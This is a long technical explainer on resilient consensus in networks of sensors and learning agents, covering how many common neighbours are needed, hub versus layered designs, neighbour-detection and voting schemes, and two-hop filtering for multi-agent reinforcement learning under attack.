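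These figures are high because they must hold for the worst arrangement of links. A designer who can choose the arrangement needs far fewer links.

### Random networks

Sensors scattered from an aircraft, for instance, may form links more or less by chance. In the simplest model, each pair of agents has a link with probability p, independently of all the others. Any third agent then has links to both E and A with probability p². There are n − 2 such agents, so the expected number of common neighbours is

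(n − 2)p².

For 30 agents, a link probability of 0.33 gives an average of three. This looks like enough for one faulty relay, but the number varies a good deal between pairs. The binomial distribution gives the expected number of pairs that fall short:

| Link probability | Expected links | Average common neighbours | Expected pairs with fewer than three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 144 | 3.0 | 174 |
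| 0.5 | 218 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 261 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 305 | 13.7 | 0.001 |

At 0.33, about 40 per cent of the pairs have too few common neighbours. Even with an average of seven, about seven pairs are likely to fall short. (Half of these will have a direct link, which is enough if only agents can be faulty.)

The worst pair matters more than the average because a guarantee has to hold wherever the faults occur. An attacker who knows the network can choose the pair with the fewest relays, and extra relays between other pairs don't protect it.

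Larger random networks need a smaller share of the possible links. With 1,000 agents and a link probability of 0.15, each agent has about 150 neighbours, and two agents have 22 in common on average. The chance that any of the roughly 500,000 pairs has fewer than three in common is at most about 2 per cent. Each agent would need 501 neighbours for the number of neighbours alone to guarantee three in common. A designer could generate a random network, calculate M² and add links where a pair has too few common neighbours.

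Real sensors are more likely to have links to others nearby, so the formula for independent links can't replace counting the neighbours each pair shares. Two sensors close together tend to share many neighbours, while two at the limit of each other's two-hop range may share only one.

### Three hubs or ten layers

Two designs for 30 agents and one faulty relay show how much the arrangement of links matters.

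In the hub network, three agents are hubs, and each is linked to all 27 non-hub agents. There are no other links, so the network has 3 × 27 = 81 links. Any two non-hub agents have the three hubs as common neighbours, and any two hubs have all 27 non-hub agents in common.

*Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* arranges the agents in layers instead. Each layer has 2f + 1 agents, which are linked to every agent in the layers before and after but not to one another. For f = 1, 30 agents make ten layers of three, with nine links between each of the nine pairs of adjacent layers, so the total is again 81 links. Two agents with one layer between them have the three agents of that layer as common neighbours.

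| | Three hubs | Ten layers | Complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 81 | 81 | 435 |
| Fewest neighbours of any agent | 3 | 3 | 29 |
| Most neighbours of any agent | 27 | 6 | 29 |
| Longest distance between two agents, in links | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Pairs with a direct link | 81 | 81 | 435 |
| Unlinked pairs with at least three common neighbours | 354 | 102 | 0 |
| Unlinked pairs with no common neighbours | 0 | 252 | 0 |

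Both designs also need the same number of links at other sizes if the agents divide evenly into layers: (2f + 1)(n − 2f − 1), or roughly 2f + 1 per agent. In the hub network, each new agent adds a link to every hub, whereas no agent in the layered network has more than six neighbours. However, each new layer makes the layered network one link longer.

In the hub network, every agent can learn every other agent's value directly or by comparing three or more copies. In the layered network, only agents up to two hops apart can do this. Of the 102 unlinked pairs that can check each other, 72 have one layer between them and 30 are within the same layer. More than half of all pairs are too far apart to have any common neighbours.

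Whether this matters depends on the algorithm. An agent that only has to check its neighbours' calculations needs the values of agents at most two hops away, and the layers supply enough copies of those. Values from further away still affect the agent through repeated averaging, but it never has to check them.

A condition that covers only agents two hops apart does not guarantee that the network is connected. Two separate groups of 15 agents, with every pair inside each group linked, would satisfy it because no two agents are exactly two hops apart. The paper on the layers therefore also requires the network to be connected, and proves that under both conditions, removing any f-local set of faulty agents leaves the honest agents connected to one another.

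The designs also differ in how many pairs of agents are affected if there are more faults than expected. Two faulty hubs can outvote the third whenever any two of the 27 other agents exchange values, so they can affect 351 pairs. Two faulty agents in the same layer can outvote the third for at most twelve pairs: the nine with that layer between them and, if it is next to an end layer, the three within the end layer.

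The layers can also withstand several faults in different places. One simulation in the same paper uses this 30-agent network with six faulty agents, one each in layers 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10. No honest agent has more than one faulty neighbour, so the faults are still 1-local.

The ten-layer network is 3-robust, even though most of its agents cannot check one another. If it were not, there would be two separate groups in which no agent had more than two neighbours outside its own group. An agent in an inner layer has six neighbours, three on each side. At least four would be in its own group, so the group would have members in both adjacent layers. Both groups would therefore extend through all ten layers. In any inner layer, an agent from each group would need at least four of the same six neighbours to be in its own group, which is impossible.

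A designer might want every pair to have enough common neighbours without relying on hubs. This takes more links. Suppose all 30 agents have the same number of neighbours, d. Each of E's neighbours has d − 1 neighbours besides E, so at most d(d − 1) two-hop paths start at E. They have to provide three paths to each of the 29 − d agents that have no link to E:

d(d − 1) ≥ 3(29 − d).

The smallest solution is d = 9, which requires at least 135 links. For larger networks, d has to grow roughly with the square root of 3n. The layered network avoids this growth only because its distant agents do not check one another.

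### Why the hubs need links to one another

The hub network with 81 links is sufficient if only agents can be faulty, because direct copies from an honest hub are then always correct. If an attacker can alter messages on links, the network is no longer safe, because a hub and an ordinary agent have no neighbours in common. Each hub is linked only to the 27 ordinary agents, and each ordinary agent only to the three hubs. If the attacker changes a hub's message on its link to an ordinary agent, that agent has no other copy to compare it with.

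Adding a link between each pair of hubs, three in all, solves the problem. A hub can then send its value to an ordinary agent directly and through each of the other two hubs. The agent therefore gets three copies, the number needed to withstand one attack.

| Pair | Paths if the hubs have no links to one another | Paths if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents | 3 through relays | 3 through relays |
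| A hub and an ordinary agent | 1 direct | 1 direct, 2 through relays |
| Two hubs | 27 through relays | 1 direct, 28 through relays |

The total rises to 84 links. Lee and Panagou use this design in both of their papers, with one hub per required path, and prove that it works whenever there are more agents than hubs. The design satisfies their (r,r′)-redundancy condition, which also rules out pairs with an intermediate number of common neighbours.

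In small networks, the design can link almost every pair of agents. Lee and Panagou's paper on Q-learning allows more attacks than their later one and requires seven paths for F = 1. With seven hubs among the ten agents in its simulation, the network has 42 of the 45 possible links. The later paper needs only three hubs for F = 1, which gives 24 links among ten agents. In its simulations, they shuffle the agents' positions every 20 training episodes to imitate a changing network, so the same agents are not always hubs. They also prove that the design is r-robust with r hubs and at least 2r − 1 agents, so they could run older algorithms on the same networks for comparison.

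The layered network has the same weakness, because agents in adjacent layers have no common neighbours. Linking the three agents within every second layer is enough to fix this. One of any two adjacent layers then has internal links, and for any agent in that layer and any agent in the other, the remaining two members of the internally linked layer can relay values between them. The change adds 15 links, for a total of 96.

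### Why rings, trees and grids fail

Many familiar networks do not have enough common neighbours to handle even one fault. In a ring of five or more agents, two agents that are two places apart share only the neighbour between them. In a tree, only one path connects any two agents, so they have at most one common neighbour. If that single neighbour changes a value it relays, the receiver has no other copy to compare it with and may not notice the change.

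A square grid does slightly better. Agents diagonally opposite each other across one square share two neighbours, so they can detect a change but cannot tell which copy is right. Two agents two steps apart in a straight line share only one neighbour. Adding diagonal links gives this pair three shared neighbours, but agents two steps apart in one direction and one in the other then share only two, and agents two steps apart in both directions share only one.

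More links per agent do not necessarily help either. In a five-dimensional hypercube, each of the 32 agents has a five-digit label of zeros and ones, and two agents have a link if their labels differ in exactly one digit. The network has 80 links and is 5-connected, so it can withstand two faulty relays if messages can take paths of any length. But agents two hops apart differ in two digits, so they share only two neighbours, one for each order of changing those digits. For example, 00000 and 00011 share 00001 and 00010. In higher dimensions each agent has more neighbours, but agents two hops apart still share only two.

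## Catching a neighbour that alters what it passes on

In a network with enough common neighbours, an agent can use the values it learns from two hops away to check its direct neighbours. In a consensus process, each agent computes its new value from its neighbours' old values by a fixed rule, so any agent that knows the old values can recompute the new one. If the result differs from what the neighbour sent, the neighbour has broken the rule, and the agent can ignore it from then on.

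Yuan and Ishii developed two detection schemes on this principle in 2021. One relies on trusted mobile devices to confirm accusations, and the other relies on votes among neighbours. Their 2024 paper, *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery*, adapts both schemes to the harder task of finding the exact average of the honest agents' starting values. Both papers assume that attackers are malicious rather than Byzantine, which means an attacker must send the same message to all its neighbours.

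### Checking a neighbour's arithmetic

At each step, every agent broadcasts a message with three parts:

- its own new value,
- the old values that went into it (its own and its neighbours'), each labelled with its owner,
- a list of the agents it has found to be malicious.

In Yuan and Ishii's averaging example, agent 2 moves from 10 to 7.4. Its neighbours, agents 1, 3, 7 and 9, hold 8, 4, 9 and 6. Agent 2 broadcasts the 7.4 along with the five inputs it averaged, which are its own 10 and its neighbours' four values. Agent 1 adds up the inputs, gets 37, and divides by five to confirm the 7.4. It also compares the inputs with what it already knows, such as its own 8 and the 10 that agent 2 broadcast one step earlier.

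Now suppose agent 2 is malicious and wants to pull the network upwards. It has several options:

| What agent 2 does | New value it broadcasts | Who can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the true inputs but announces a higher value | 12 | Every neighbour, because the inputs average 7.4 |
| Changes its own old value from 10 to 33 | 12 | Every neighbour, because all of them heard the 10 |
| Leaves out agent 3's value | 8.25 | Every neighbour that knows who agent 2's neighbours are |
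| Changes agent 3's value from 4 to 27 | 12 | Agent 3, and any other neighbour that knows agent 3's value |

Agent 2 could try to justify leaving out agent 3 by accusing it of being malicious. The agents therefore also compare their lists of suspects, and an agent that makes a false accusation counts as malicious itself.

Changing agent 3's value is the hardest of these attacks to detect. Agent 3 notices it only because agent 2 has to send everyone the same message. A Byzantine agent could hide the change from agent 3 by sending it the true 4 and sending 27 to the others. If agent 7 has no link to agent 3, it receives five inputs that average 12 and has nothing to compare the 27 with. Either agent 3 must warn agent 7, or agent 7 must find out from other relays what agent 3 sent.

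### One honest witness and a mobile detector

A malicious agent could use false warnings to get honest agents excluded, so Yuan and Ishii's first scheme adds mobile devices that are never faulty. When an agent reports a neighbour, the nearest device travels to it, collects that step's messages from the agent and its neighbours, and checks the accusation. If the report is true, the device tells the whole network over a secure channel to ignore the accused agent. If it is false, the network ignores the accuser. The devices need to move only when an agent makes a report, whereas in an earlier scheme by Zhao, He and Chen they circulate constantly and do the detecting themselves.

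With this help, one honest witness to each false message is enough. A malicious agent whose neighbours are all honest always has such a witness, because the owner of any value it alters receives the altered version. Two linked malicious agents may have no honest witness.

Suppose four agents form a line, X–P–Q–Y, and all of them hold 20. P and Q are malicious. P announces 30 and lists its inputs as 20 from X, its own 20, and 50 from Q. These average 30, and X can confirm the two 20s but not the 50. Y heard Q send 20 but cannot hear P's report, and Q does not object. Q can deceive Y in the same way with a false value from P. If an honest agent Z had links to both P and Q, it would have heard Q send 20 and then heard P report it as 50.

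To guarantee such a witness under the f-total model, every pair of linked agents needs at least f − 1 common neighbours. The proof works by counting:

- If two linked agents have only f − 2 common neighbours, all of these could be malicious along with the pair itself. That makes f malicious agents, and no honest agent hears both members of the pair.
- If they have f − 1 common neighbours and both are malicious, at most f − 2 other agents can be malicious. At least one common neighbour is therefore honest.

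The honest agents must also stay connected once they ignore the malicious ones. This is certain if the network is (f + 1)-connected.

These conditions are very easy to meet when there is one malicious agent. The network only needs to be 2-connected, as a ring is, and linked agents need no common neighbours. For three malicious agents, Yuan and Ishii simulate a 4-connected network of nine agents in which linked agents share at least two neighbours. The honest agents have almost reached consensus by step 4, when two adjacent malicious agents start altering each other's values. They detect both malicious agents at step 5. The same network has too few links for W-MSR, a standard algorithm in which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives.

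### Voting instead of a trusted detector

The second scheme needs no trusted device. Agent 7 determines what agent 3 sent by taking the majority of the copies in its neighbours' messages, then checks agent 2's message against the result. It accepts an accusation only if at least f + 1 neighbours make it, since at least one of them must be honest.

The network has to satisfy a condition for every agent i, every neighbour j that i checks, and every other agent h whose value j uses. Either

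- i hears h directly, or
- at least 2f + 1 two-hop paths lead from h to i, counting the one through j.

Yuan and Ishii prove that detection is guaranteed if and only if this condition holds, under both the f-total and the f-local model.

To see why it is necessary, suppose i cannot hear h and only 2f paths lead from h to i. If j and f − 1 of the other relays report the same false value for h, agent i receives no majority value, so j escapes detection.

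Having 2f + 1 paths is sufficient because the majority is then always right, so agent i can recover h's value and all of j's other inputs by majority vote. If h breaks the rule, its honest neighbours detect this and report it in the next step, so i learns in the same way whether j should have ignored h. Agent i can then repeat j's calculation and detect any false input, false accusation or wrong result in j's message.

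This also works when P and Q collude. If 2f + 1 paths lead from Q to X, at least f + 1 honest relays report to X that Q sent 20, so P cannot pass off 50 as Q's value.

### Undoing the damage already done

Ignoring a malicious agent does not remove its earlier influence, because its neighbours have already included its values in their own. This matters when the agents need the exact average. In a power grid, for example, generators may use averaging to divide a fixed total demand, and their shares must add up to that total.

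The 2024 paper solves this with running sums. Each agent has an amount, initially its starting value, and a weight, initially 1. At every step it divides both into equal shares, keeps one share, sends one to each neighbour, and adds up the shares it receives. The ratio of amount to weight approaches the average of the starting values at every agent. Each agent broadcasts the total of all its shares so far rather than each share separately, and its neighbours subtract the previous total to find the latest share.

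Each agent therefore always has a record of how much it has exchanged with each neighbour. Suppose P has received shares totalling 15 from Q and sent Q shares totalling 9 when it detects that Q is malicious. P subtracts 15 from its amount and adds 9, and it corrects its weight in the same way. Once every honest agent has done this for all its malicious neighbours, the honest agents' amounts again add up to the sum of their starting values.

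An agent now has to detect malicious agents among those it sends to as well as those it hears from, or it will lose some of its shares. If all links work both ways, the two groups are the same and the voting condition does not change. A connected network that meets this condition will then reach the right average.

The condition is stricter when links are one-way. Each agent also needs a direct link or 2f + 1 two-hop paths from every agent it sends to, and from every agent that its own sources send to. Every honest agent must also be able to reach every other honest agent after any f-local set of malicious agents is removed. For ordinary consensus, it is enough that one agent can still reach all the others.

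### What the simulations tested

The 2024 paper tests the voting scheme on four networks, one of them with and without three of its links:

| Network | Malicious agents | Attack | Honest average | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents | 1 | Alters one neighbour's value | 4.8 | Yes |
| 6 agents, three links removed | 1 | The same | 4.8 | No |
| 14 agents | 2 | One sends a fixed value, the other later alters its inputs | 6.75 | Yes |
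| 8 agents | 5 | All change their values arbitrarily at step 3 | 10 | Yes |
| 30 agents in ten layers | 6 | Adjacent attackers alter each other's values from step 9 | 6.42 | Yes |

In the six-agent network, agent 6 follows the rule at first and then changes the value it received from agent 2. Without the three links, only agents 2 and 4 can detect this. Agents 1, 3 and 5 do not get enough copies of agent 2's value, so they keep using agent 6's false results.

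In the run with 14 agents, the starting values average 6.5. Agent 14 switches to a fixed value after step 3, and its neighbours detect it one step later and remove its contribution. By step 11 the others have almost settled on 6.385, the average without agent 14. Agent 2, which has behaved normally until then, begins to alter its neighbours' values. After its neighbours detect it too, the remaining twelve agents reach 6.75. The neighbours could remove agent 2's influence even though consensus was almost complete, because they could still subtract everything it had sent them.

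The 30-agent run includes three pairs of adjacent colluders, a case that several other detection schemes exclude.

These are single runs on networks chosen to meet the condition or, in one case, to break it. They illustrate the theorems but do not show how often an ordinary network would meet the condition. A test in the 2021 paper gives more evidence on that. Yuan and Ishii scattered 100 sensors at random over a 100 by 100 square and linked those within a given radius of each other. They varied the radius and the number of malicious sensors, and ran each setting 20 times.

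In one attack, the malicious sensors constantly sent the value 120. Both schemes did about as well as ordinary averaging does with no attackers, and succeeded in every run once the radius reached about 20. W-MSR did worse as the number of attackers grew. In the other attack, each malicious sensor altered the value of a randomly chosen neighbour and then followed the rule. The scheme with mobile devices still did well, but the voting scheme did worse than W-MSR.

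The difference is probably because the two attacks require different checks. A constant 120 does not match the inputs in the sensor's own message, so simple arithmetic exposes it. Voting can expose an altered input only if there are enough two-hop paths, which randomly scattered sensors often lack.

Yuan and Ishii then added 16 relay stations that only repeated what they heard from sensors, each with a range 27 units longer than a sensor's. With these stations, the voting scheme did almost as well as the one with mobile devices. But the simulation treats the stations as a source of extra links and does not let them fail, so the scheme partly depends on trusted special equipment, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary.

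### How three honest agents can withstand five malicious ones

Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that without signatures, honest agents can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of all agents are faulty. In the eight-agent simulation, five were malicious and the other three still found their average.

This is possible because the one-third limit applies to Byzantine agents. Here, every agent must broadcast the same message to all its neighbours. Seven of the eight agents hear everyone else directly, so they have all the inputs they need without relying on anyone's report. The honest agents among these seven receive identical messages and therefore reach the same verdicts, however many agents are malicious.

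Agent 2 is the exception because four of its links carry messages only away from it. It receives messages from just three agents and has to learn the other values by majority vote. At most one of those three may be malicious. Honest agents can therefore be a minority in the whole network, as long as they are a majority among the relays of any agent that has to vote.

In a complete network, both schemes work as long as at least two agents are honest. W-MSR needs an honest majority even in a complete network, because its agents judge values only by how extreme they are. If the network is incomplete and the malicious agents could be anywhere, the voting scheme also requires an honest majority. The five malicious agents in the simulation exceed that limit, but the scheme still succeeds because of where they are.

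### If malicious agents are never neighbours

Several detection schemes assume that no two malicious agents have a link between them. The owner of an altered value is then always honest, so these schemes don't need votes or extra common neighbours. Yuan and Ishii object that nobody can guarantee this without knowing in advance which agents will be malicious, and that two neighbours can also accidentally fail at the same time. The assumption has still let other researchers add some useful features.

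In *Resilient Average Consensus*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2022) use such checks to let agents correct small mistakes without excluding anyone. Suppose an agent with four neighbours should announce 7.4 but announces 8.4. Each neighbour lowers its own value by 0.25, which keeps the total across the network unchanged. If an agent misreports a neighbour's value, that neighbour makes the correction alone. The agents isolate a neighbour only if its error exceeds a limit, which shrinks exponentially so that the values can still converge.

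If links sometimes fail, an agent may miss some of its neighbour's errors. It then assumes that the missed errors were, on average, the same as those it saw. This makes the result right on average over many runs, though it can be off in any single run.

This tolerance also lets attackers present their own errors as corrections, because honest agents now depart from the averaging rule too when they make corrections. Zheng and colleagues have agents signal when they have detected an attack, and they limit how quickly corrections may change. But they have to assume that attackers either cannot alter the signal or do not know the limit, and either would be hard to guarantee.

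Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García (2023), in *Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations*, reduce the number of checks. Yuan and Ishii's agents check every neighbour at every step, since a false value that nobody notices at the time would leave no trace in later messages. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García use the fact that an honest agent's account always balances:

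current value = starting value + shares received − shares given away.

For example, three agents in a line start with 3, 12 and 6, and at each step every agent gives a third of its value to each neighbour. The middle agent holds 12, then 7, then 7 again. Over the two steps it gives away 12.67 and receives 7.67, so it should hold 12 + 7.67 − 12.67 = 7, which it does. If it had secretly added 5 to its value at some point, its value would be 5 too high at every later check, so agents can check one another at random times. If an agent manipulated its value earlier but now holds the correct amount, it has not changed the final average, though it may have delayed the agents in reaching it.

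To check a neighbour, an agent needs the running sums of agents two hops away. It receives these directly, for instance because every agent can transmit at higher power when necessary, so no relay handles them and the agent does not need to vote on them. However, a mismatch does not show whether the neighbour or one of the neighbour's neighbours has lied, so the agent waits one step. An honest neighbour will also have noticed the lie and will stop using the liar's values. If the neighbour excludes nobody, the agent concludes that the neighbour is malicious.

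In a simulation with 20 agents, three malicious ones add random amounts to their values, and the other 17 still reach their exact average of 11.35 after about 60 steps. This tests only the corrections, because the program supplies the agents' verdicts about one another, at random for the first 20 steps and correctly after that.

Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García also give an example in which adjacent colluders defeat their method. Six agents form a line, and agents 5 and 6 are malicious. Agent 5 can attribute any change in its value to agent 6. Agent 4 sees that the two agents' messages are consistent, but only agent 5 can check agent 6's calculations.

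### Objections and alternatives

A common objection to detection methods is that they need too many links. Akgün, Aydın and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks*, criticise them for requiring a well-connected network, a limit on the number of malicious agents, and information from beyond an agent's direct neighbours. They propose using physical evidence instead, such as the direction of a radio signal, which can show that one transmitter is posing as several agents or lying about its location. A single observation is unreliable, but agents accumulate observations over time and eventually classify all their neighbours correctly, even if the attackers act only intermittently. This approach requires only that the honest agents be connected to one another.

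With this method, false values that agents accept before identifying the attackers can shift the final result. The evidence also has to differ on average between honest and malicious transmissions, so a captured sensor that transmits normally from its usual place but reports a false temperature might go undetected.

Yuan and Ishii acknowledge that the voting condition can require many links locally, but point out that designers can build large networks that meet it, such as the one with ten layers. This answers the concern well when designers can choose where the links go, though the 100-sensor test suggests that it is less helpful when they can't.

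The agents also have to know who their neighbours' neighbours are. Yuan and Ishii say that this is a small burden when sensors stay in one place, and that some other detection methods require a map of the whole network. W-MSR needs neither kind of information, but it can't identify the attackers. The requirement is harder to meet for moving robots, because their lists of neighbours' neighbours keep changing and a malicious neighbour may supply the update.

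Excluding malicious agents may also split the network. In a ten-agent simulation in *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks*, isolating one attacker cuts two honest agents off from the rest, which causes an earlier detection method to fail. In the paper's own method, agents form new links from a list of permitted ones whenever they detect an attacker. Yuan and Ishii's connectivity conditions already rule out such a split if the number of malicious agents stays within the limit, so new links would be most useful when the number exceeds that limit.

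In the minimal version of that method, each agent listens to only one neighbour, so it has no second copy of that neighbour's inputs. The attackers in this model can also tell different agents different things. The paper's theorem does not require a minimum number of paths for learning the inputs, so it relies on a detector that somehow always identifies the attackers.

Some recent work avoids checking neighbours' calculations altogether:

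- *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) has agents discard extreme values, but includes relayed values in the comparison. In a network where every agent hears at least six others and three agents are malicious, consensus fails with direct values alone and succeeds with two-hop relaying.
- *Average consensus with resilience and privacy guarantees without losing accuracy* (2025) compares the results of averaging in different parts of the network. Parts without faulty agents reach the true average of their members, while the faulty agents determine the result in the others. This may take many comparisons, since there are 4,060 ways to leave out three agents from 30.
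- *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (2026) uses reputations and does not require designers to choose f in advance, as they must for Yuan and Ishii's schemes.

*Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus and Distributed Optimization against Agent-Based and Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2025) describes two-hop monitoring as a method for single numbers and then considers values with several coordinates, such as positions. Two-hop monitoring seems able to detect alterations to these values too, because an agent can recompute each coordinate separately. Agents in the ten-agent simulation with new links do this for values with three coordinates.

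No check of this kind can expose a false starting value. A malicious sensor might measure 20 degrees, report 90, and then follow the averaging rule exactly. An honest sensor next to a fire would send the same messages. Yuan and Ishii therefore have agents reject any starting value outside a preset range. If 30 sensors may start anywhere from 0 to 100 degrees, one false starting value can move their average by at most 3.3 degrees. A narrower range would reduce the possible error but make the agents more likely to exclude the sensor next to the fire.

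## Accepting only values that enough relays confirm

Yuan and Ishii's agents use relayed values to detect neighbours that break the rules, but an agent can also include relayed values directly in its own average if enough copies of each value agree. Lee and Panagou introduced a filter of this kind in April 2026 for Q-learning, a method for learning which actions carry the smallest penalty. In September, they extended it to actor-critic learning, which works better on large problems. If every agent is honest and an attacker can interfere only with links, the agents reach exactly the result they would have reached without an attack, whereas earlier methods generally only get close to it.

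### Learning from costs that other agents cannot see

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes the rewards or costs, and learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared environment. The goal here is to find the policy with the lowest average cost for the whole group, but each agent observes only its own cost. For example, if the agents are robots and a delivery plan saves one robot's battery but drains another's, neither can determine from its own battery whether the plan is good for the team. The agents therefore average their estimates with those of their neighbours.

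The April paper builds on QD-learning, which Kar, Moura and Poor published in 2013. Each agent keeps a Q-value for every combination of situation and action. This is its estimate of the total cost of taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each action, the agent changes the corresponding Q-value by

α(c + γQ′ − Q) + β × (the sum of Qₙ − Q over all neighbours).

Here c is the agent's own cost, Q′ is its lowest Q-value in the new situation, and Qₙ is a neighbour's Q-value. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. The first term updates the agent's Q-value using its own experience, and the second moves it towards the neighbours' Q-values. Both α and β shrink over time, but α shrinks faster, so averaging with neighbours gradually dominates. Without attacks, all agents reach the Q-values that a single learner would find if it could see everyone's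 costs.

A table with every situation and action soon becomes too large, so actor-critic methods use formulas with adjustable parameters instead. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its actions, and a critic, which estimates how good a situation is. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018), which the September paper takes as its starting point, each agent adjusts its critic using its private reward and then averages the parameters with its neighbours. It learns a formula for the team's average reward in the same way, and uses this formula and the critic to improve its actor.

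One uncooperative agent can determine what the others learn in such a process. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that if one agent learns only from its own reward and ignores its neighbours, all the others end up maximising that agent's reward. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, similarly prove that if one agent never changes its Q-values, the other agents' Q-values converge to them.

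### The filter, step by step

In the September version, each agent does the following at every step:

1. It updates its parameters using its own reward.
2. It sends the new parameters to all its neighbours, labelled with its index number.
3. It forwards everything its neighbours have just sent it.
4. It sorts the copies it has received by the origin on the label, keeping at most one copy per origin from each relay. A message straight from the origin also counts as one copy.
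5. For each origin, it finds the most frequent copy and accepts it if it occurs at least as often as the acceptance threshold requires.
6. It averages the accepted parameters with its own.

The limit of one copy per relay matters because an attacker on the link D–A could pack ten false copies labelled E into a single message. Copies must also match exactly, which is reasonable because relays forward the numbers without recalculating them, so two unaltered copies are always identical.

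If no copy reaches the threshold, the agent leaves that origin out of the average for this step only. It doesn't mark any node or link as faulty and keeps no record, so the attacker gains nothing by moving to different links at the next step.

### Two lemmas

Whether two agents accept each other's values depends on how many separate paths of length at most two connect them, including any direct link. The r-2-hop graph has the same agents as the network but links two of them if they have at least r such paths. A network is (r,r′)-redundant, with r′ smaller than r, if it meets two conditions:

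- its r-2-hop graph is connected, and
- any two agents without a link in that graph have at most r′ such paths.

No pair may therefore have a number of paths between r′ and r.

In the September version, Lee and Panagou use F to limit the total number of attacks across both rounds, set the threshold at r − F, and require r > 2F and r′ = r − 2F − 1.

According to one result, no agent ever accepts an altered value. At most F of A's copies of E's value can be false. Since r is greater than 2F, the threshold r − F is greater than F, and no false value can reach it. This argument does not depend on the shape of the network, so it still holds if the robots' movement temporarily breaks the redundancy condition, as long as the attacker stays within its limit.

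The other lemma is that acceptance is always mutual. Suppose there are s paths between E and A. The attacker can spoil up to F of the true copies on their way to A. It can also add up to F true copies by inserting E's real value into messages from relays that have no link to E. A therefore receives between s − F and s + F true copies.

- If s is at least r, A receives at least r − F true copies, which is enough to accept the value.
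- If s is at most r − 2F − 1, A receives at most r − F − 1, which is one too few.

The attack makes no difference in either case. E and A have the same number of paths in both directions, so A accepts E's value exactly when E accepts A's. Two nodes accept each other's values exactly when they have a link in the r-2-hop graph.

An attacker can make acceptance one-sided by inserting a true value or removing a copy of one. In the network of five sensors, A and B have a direct link but no common neighbours, so with a threshold of 2, neither normally accepts the other's value. If the attacker inserts B's true reading into C's message to A, A has two matching copies and accepts the reading, while B still rejects A's. B and C have two paths between them, so they normally accept each other's readings. If the attacker drops one copy of C's reading on the way to B, B rejects that reading, while C still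 accepts B's.

### Why acceptance has to be mutual

One-sided acceptance shifts the average even if every value is true. For an example of mutual acceptance, suppose X, Y and Z hold 10, 20 and 60, with an average of 30. X and Y accept each other's values, and so do Y and Z. Each agent gives each accepted value a weight of one third and its own value the remaining weight. After one step they hold 13.3, 30 and 46.7, which still add up to 90, and further steps bring all three to 30.

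Now suppose Z rejects Y's value in the first step but Y accepts Z's. Z stays at 60, so the three values add up to 103.3. Even if Y and Z accept each other's values from then on, the agents will settle at 34.4. If Z rejects Y's value every time, Z has the same effect as an agent that never changes its value, even though it is honest, and X and Y will eventually move all the way to 60.

The mathematical condition is that the weights are doubly stochastic, meaning that the weights each agent assigns add up to 1, and so do the weights that all agents together assign to any one agent. Without this property, repeated averaging with fixed weights fails to reach the true average from some sets of starting values, according to a theorem in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks* (2012). Lee and Panagou use the same weights as in the example, 1/n for each accepted value among n agents. *Fully Distributed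 Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers in Digraphs* (2021) notes that such weights are doubly stochastic if all links work both ways, but not necessarily otherwise.

Filters that discard extreme values easily lose this property, because each agent decides separately what is extreme. In the rule by Xie and colleagues, an agent discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it. Suppose five agents can all hear one another and hold 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. Nobody attacks them, but they use the rule with F = 1 and give each value they keep a weight of one fifth:

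| Agent's value | Values it discards | Values it keeps | Its next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20, 30, 40 | 22 |
| 20 | 10, 100 | 30, 40 | 26 |
| 30 | 10, 100 | 20, 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 10, 100 | 20, 30 | 34 |
| 100 | 10 | 20, 30, 40 | 58 |

The agent with value 100 listens to three others, but no other agent listens to it. The average falls from 40 to 34 in one step, and the agents eventually settle at 30.

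Xie and colleagues acknowledge this loss and bound it. With their rule, every honest agent's Q-values end up within R of the correct ones, where R is the largest difference between the Q-values that any two honest agents would learn on their own. R is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between their expected costs. With γ = 0.9 and costs that differ by up to 50, this bound is 500. The agents are guaranteed to find the best action only if its Q-value differs from every alternative's by at least 2R, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the agents have similar costs.

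With mutual acceptance and no altered values, the filtered process is ordinary learning on the r-2-hop graph, so the existing proofs for attack-free networks apply. In the April version, all Q-values converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. In the September version, the critics and the reward estimates converge to their attack-free limits. The actors then settle, as in ordinary actor-critic methods, on a policy that small adjustments cannot improve but that may not be the best overall.

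### How restrictive the gap is

For one attack per step, the smallest possible choice is r = 3 and r′ = 0, with a threshold of 2. Any two agents that share a direct link or a common neighbour must then have at least three paths of length at most two between them.

A larger r moves the gap without making it narrower. It always covers 2F consecutive numbers. For F = 1:

| r | r′ | Threshold | Numbers of paths that no pair may have |
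|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 and 4 |

With r = 4, two linked agents may have no common neighbours, but they then ignore each other's values, so the pairs with at least four paths must connect the network by themselves. They cannot do this if the agents form two groups with links only between the groups, because linked agents then never have a common neighbour and no value can pass from one group to the other, whatever r is. The original ten-layer network is an example, with the odd layers in one group and the even layers in the other.

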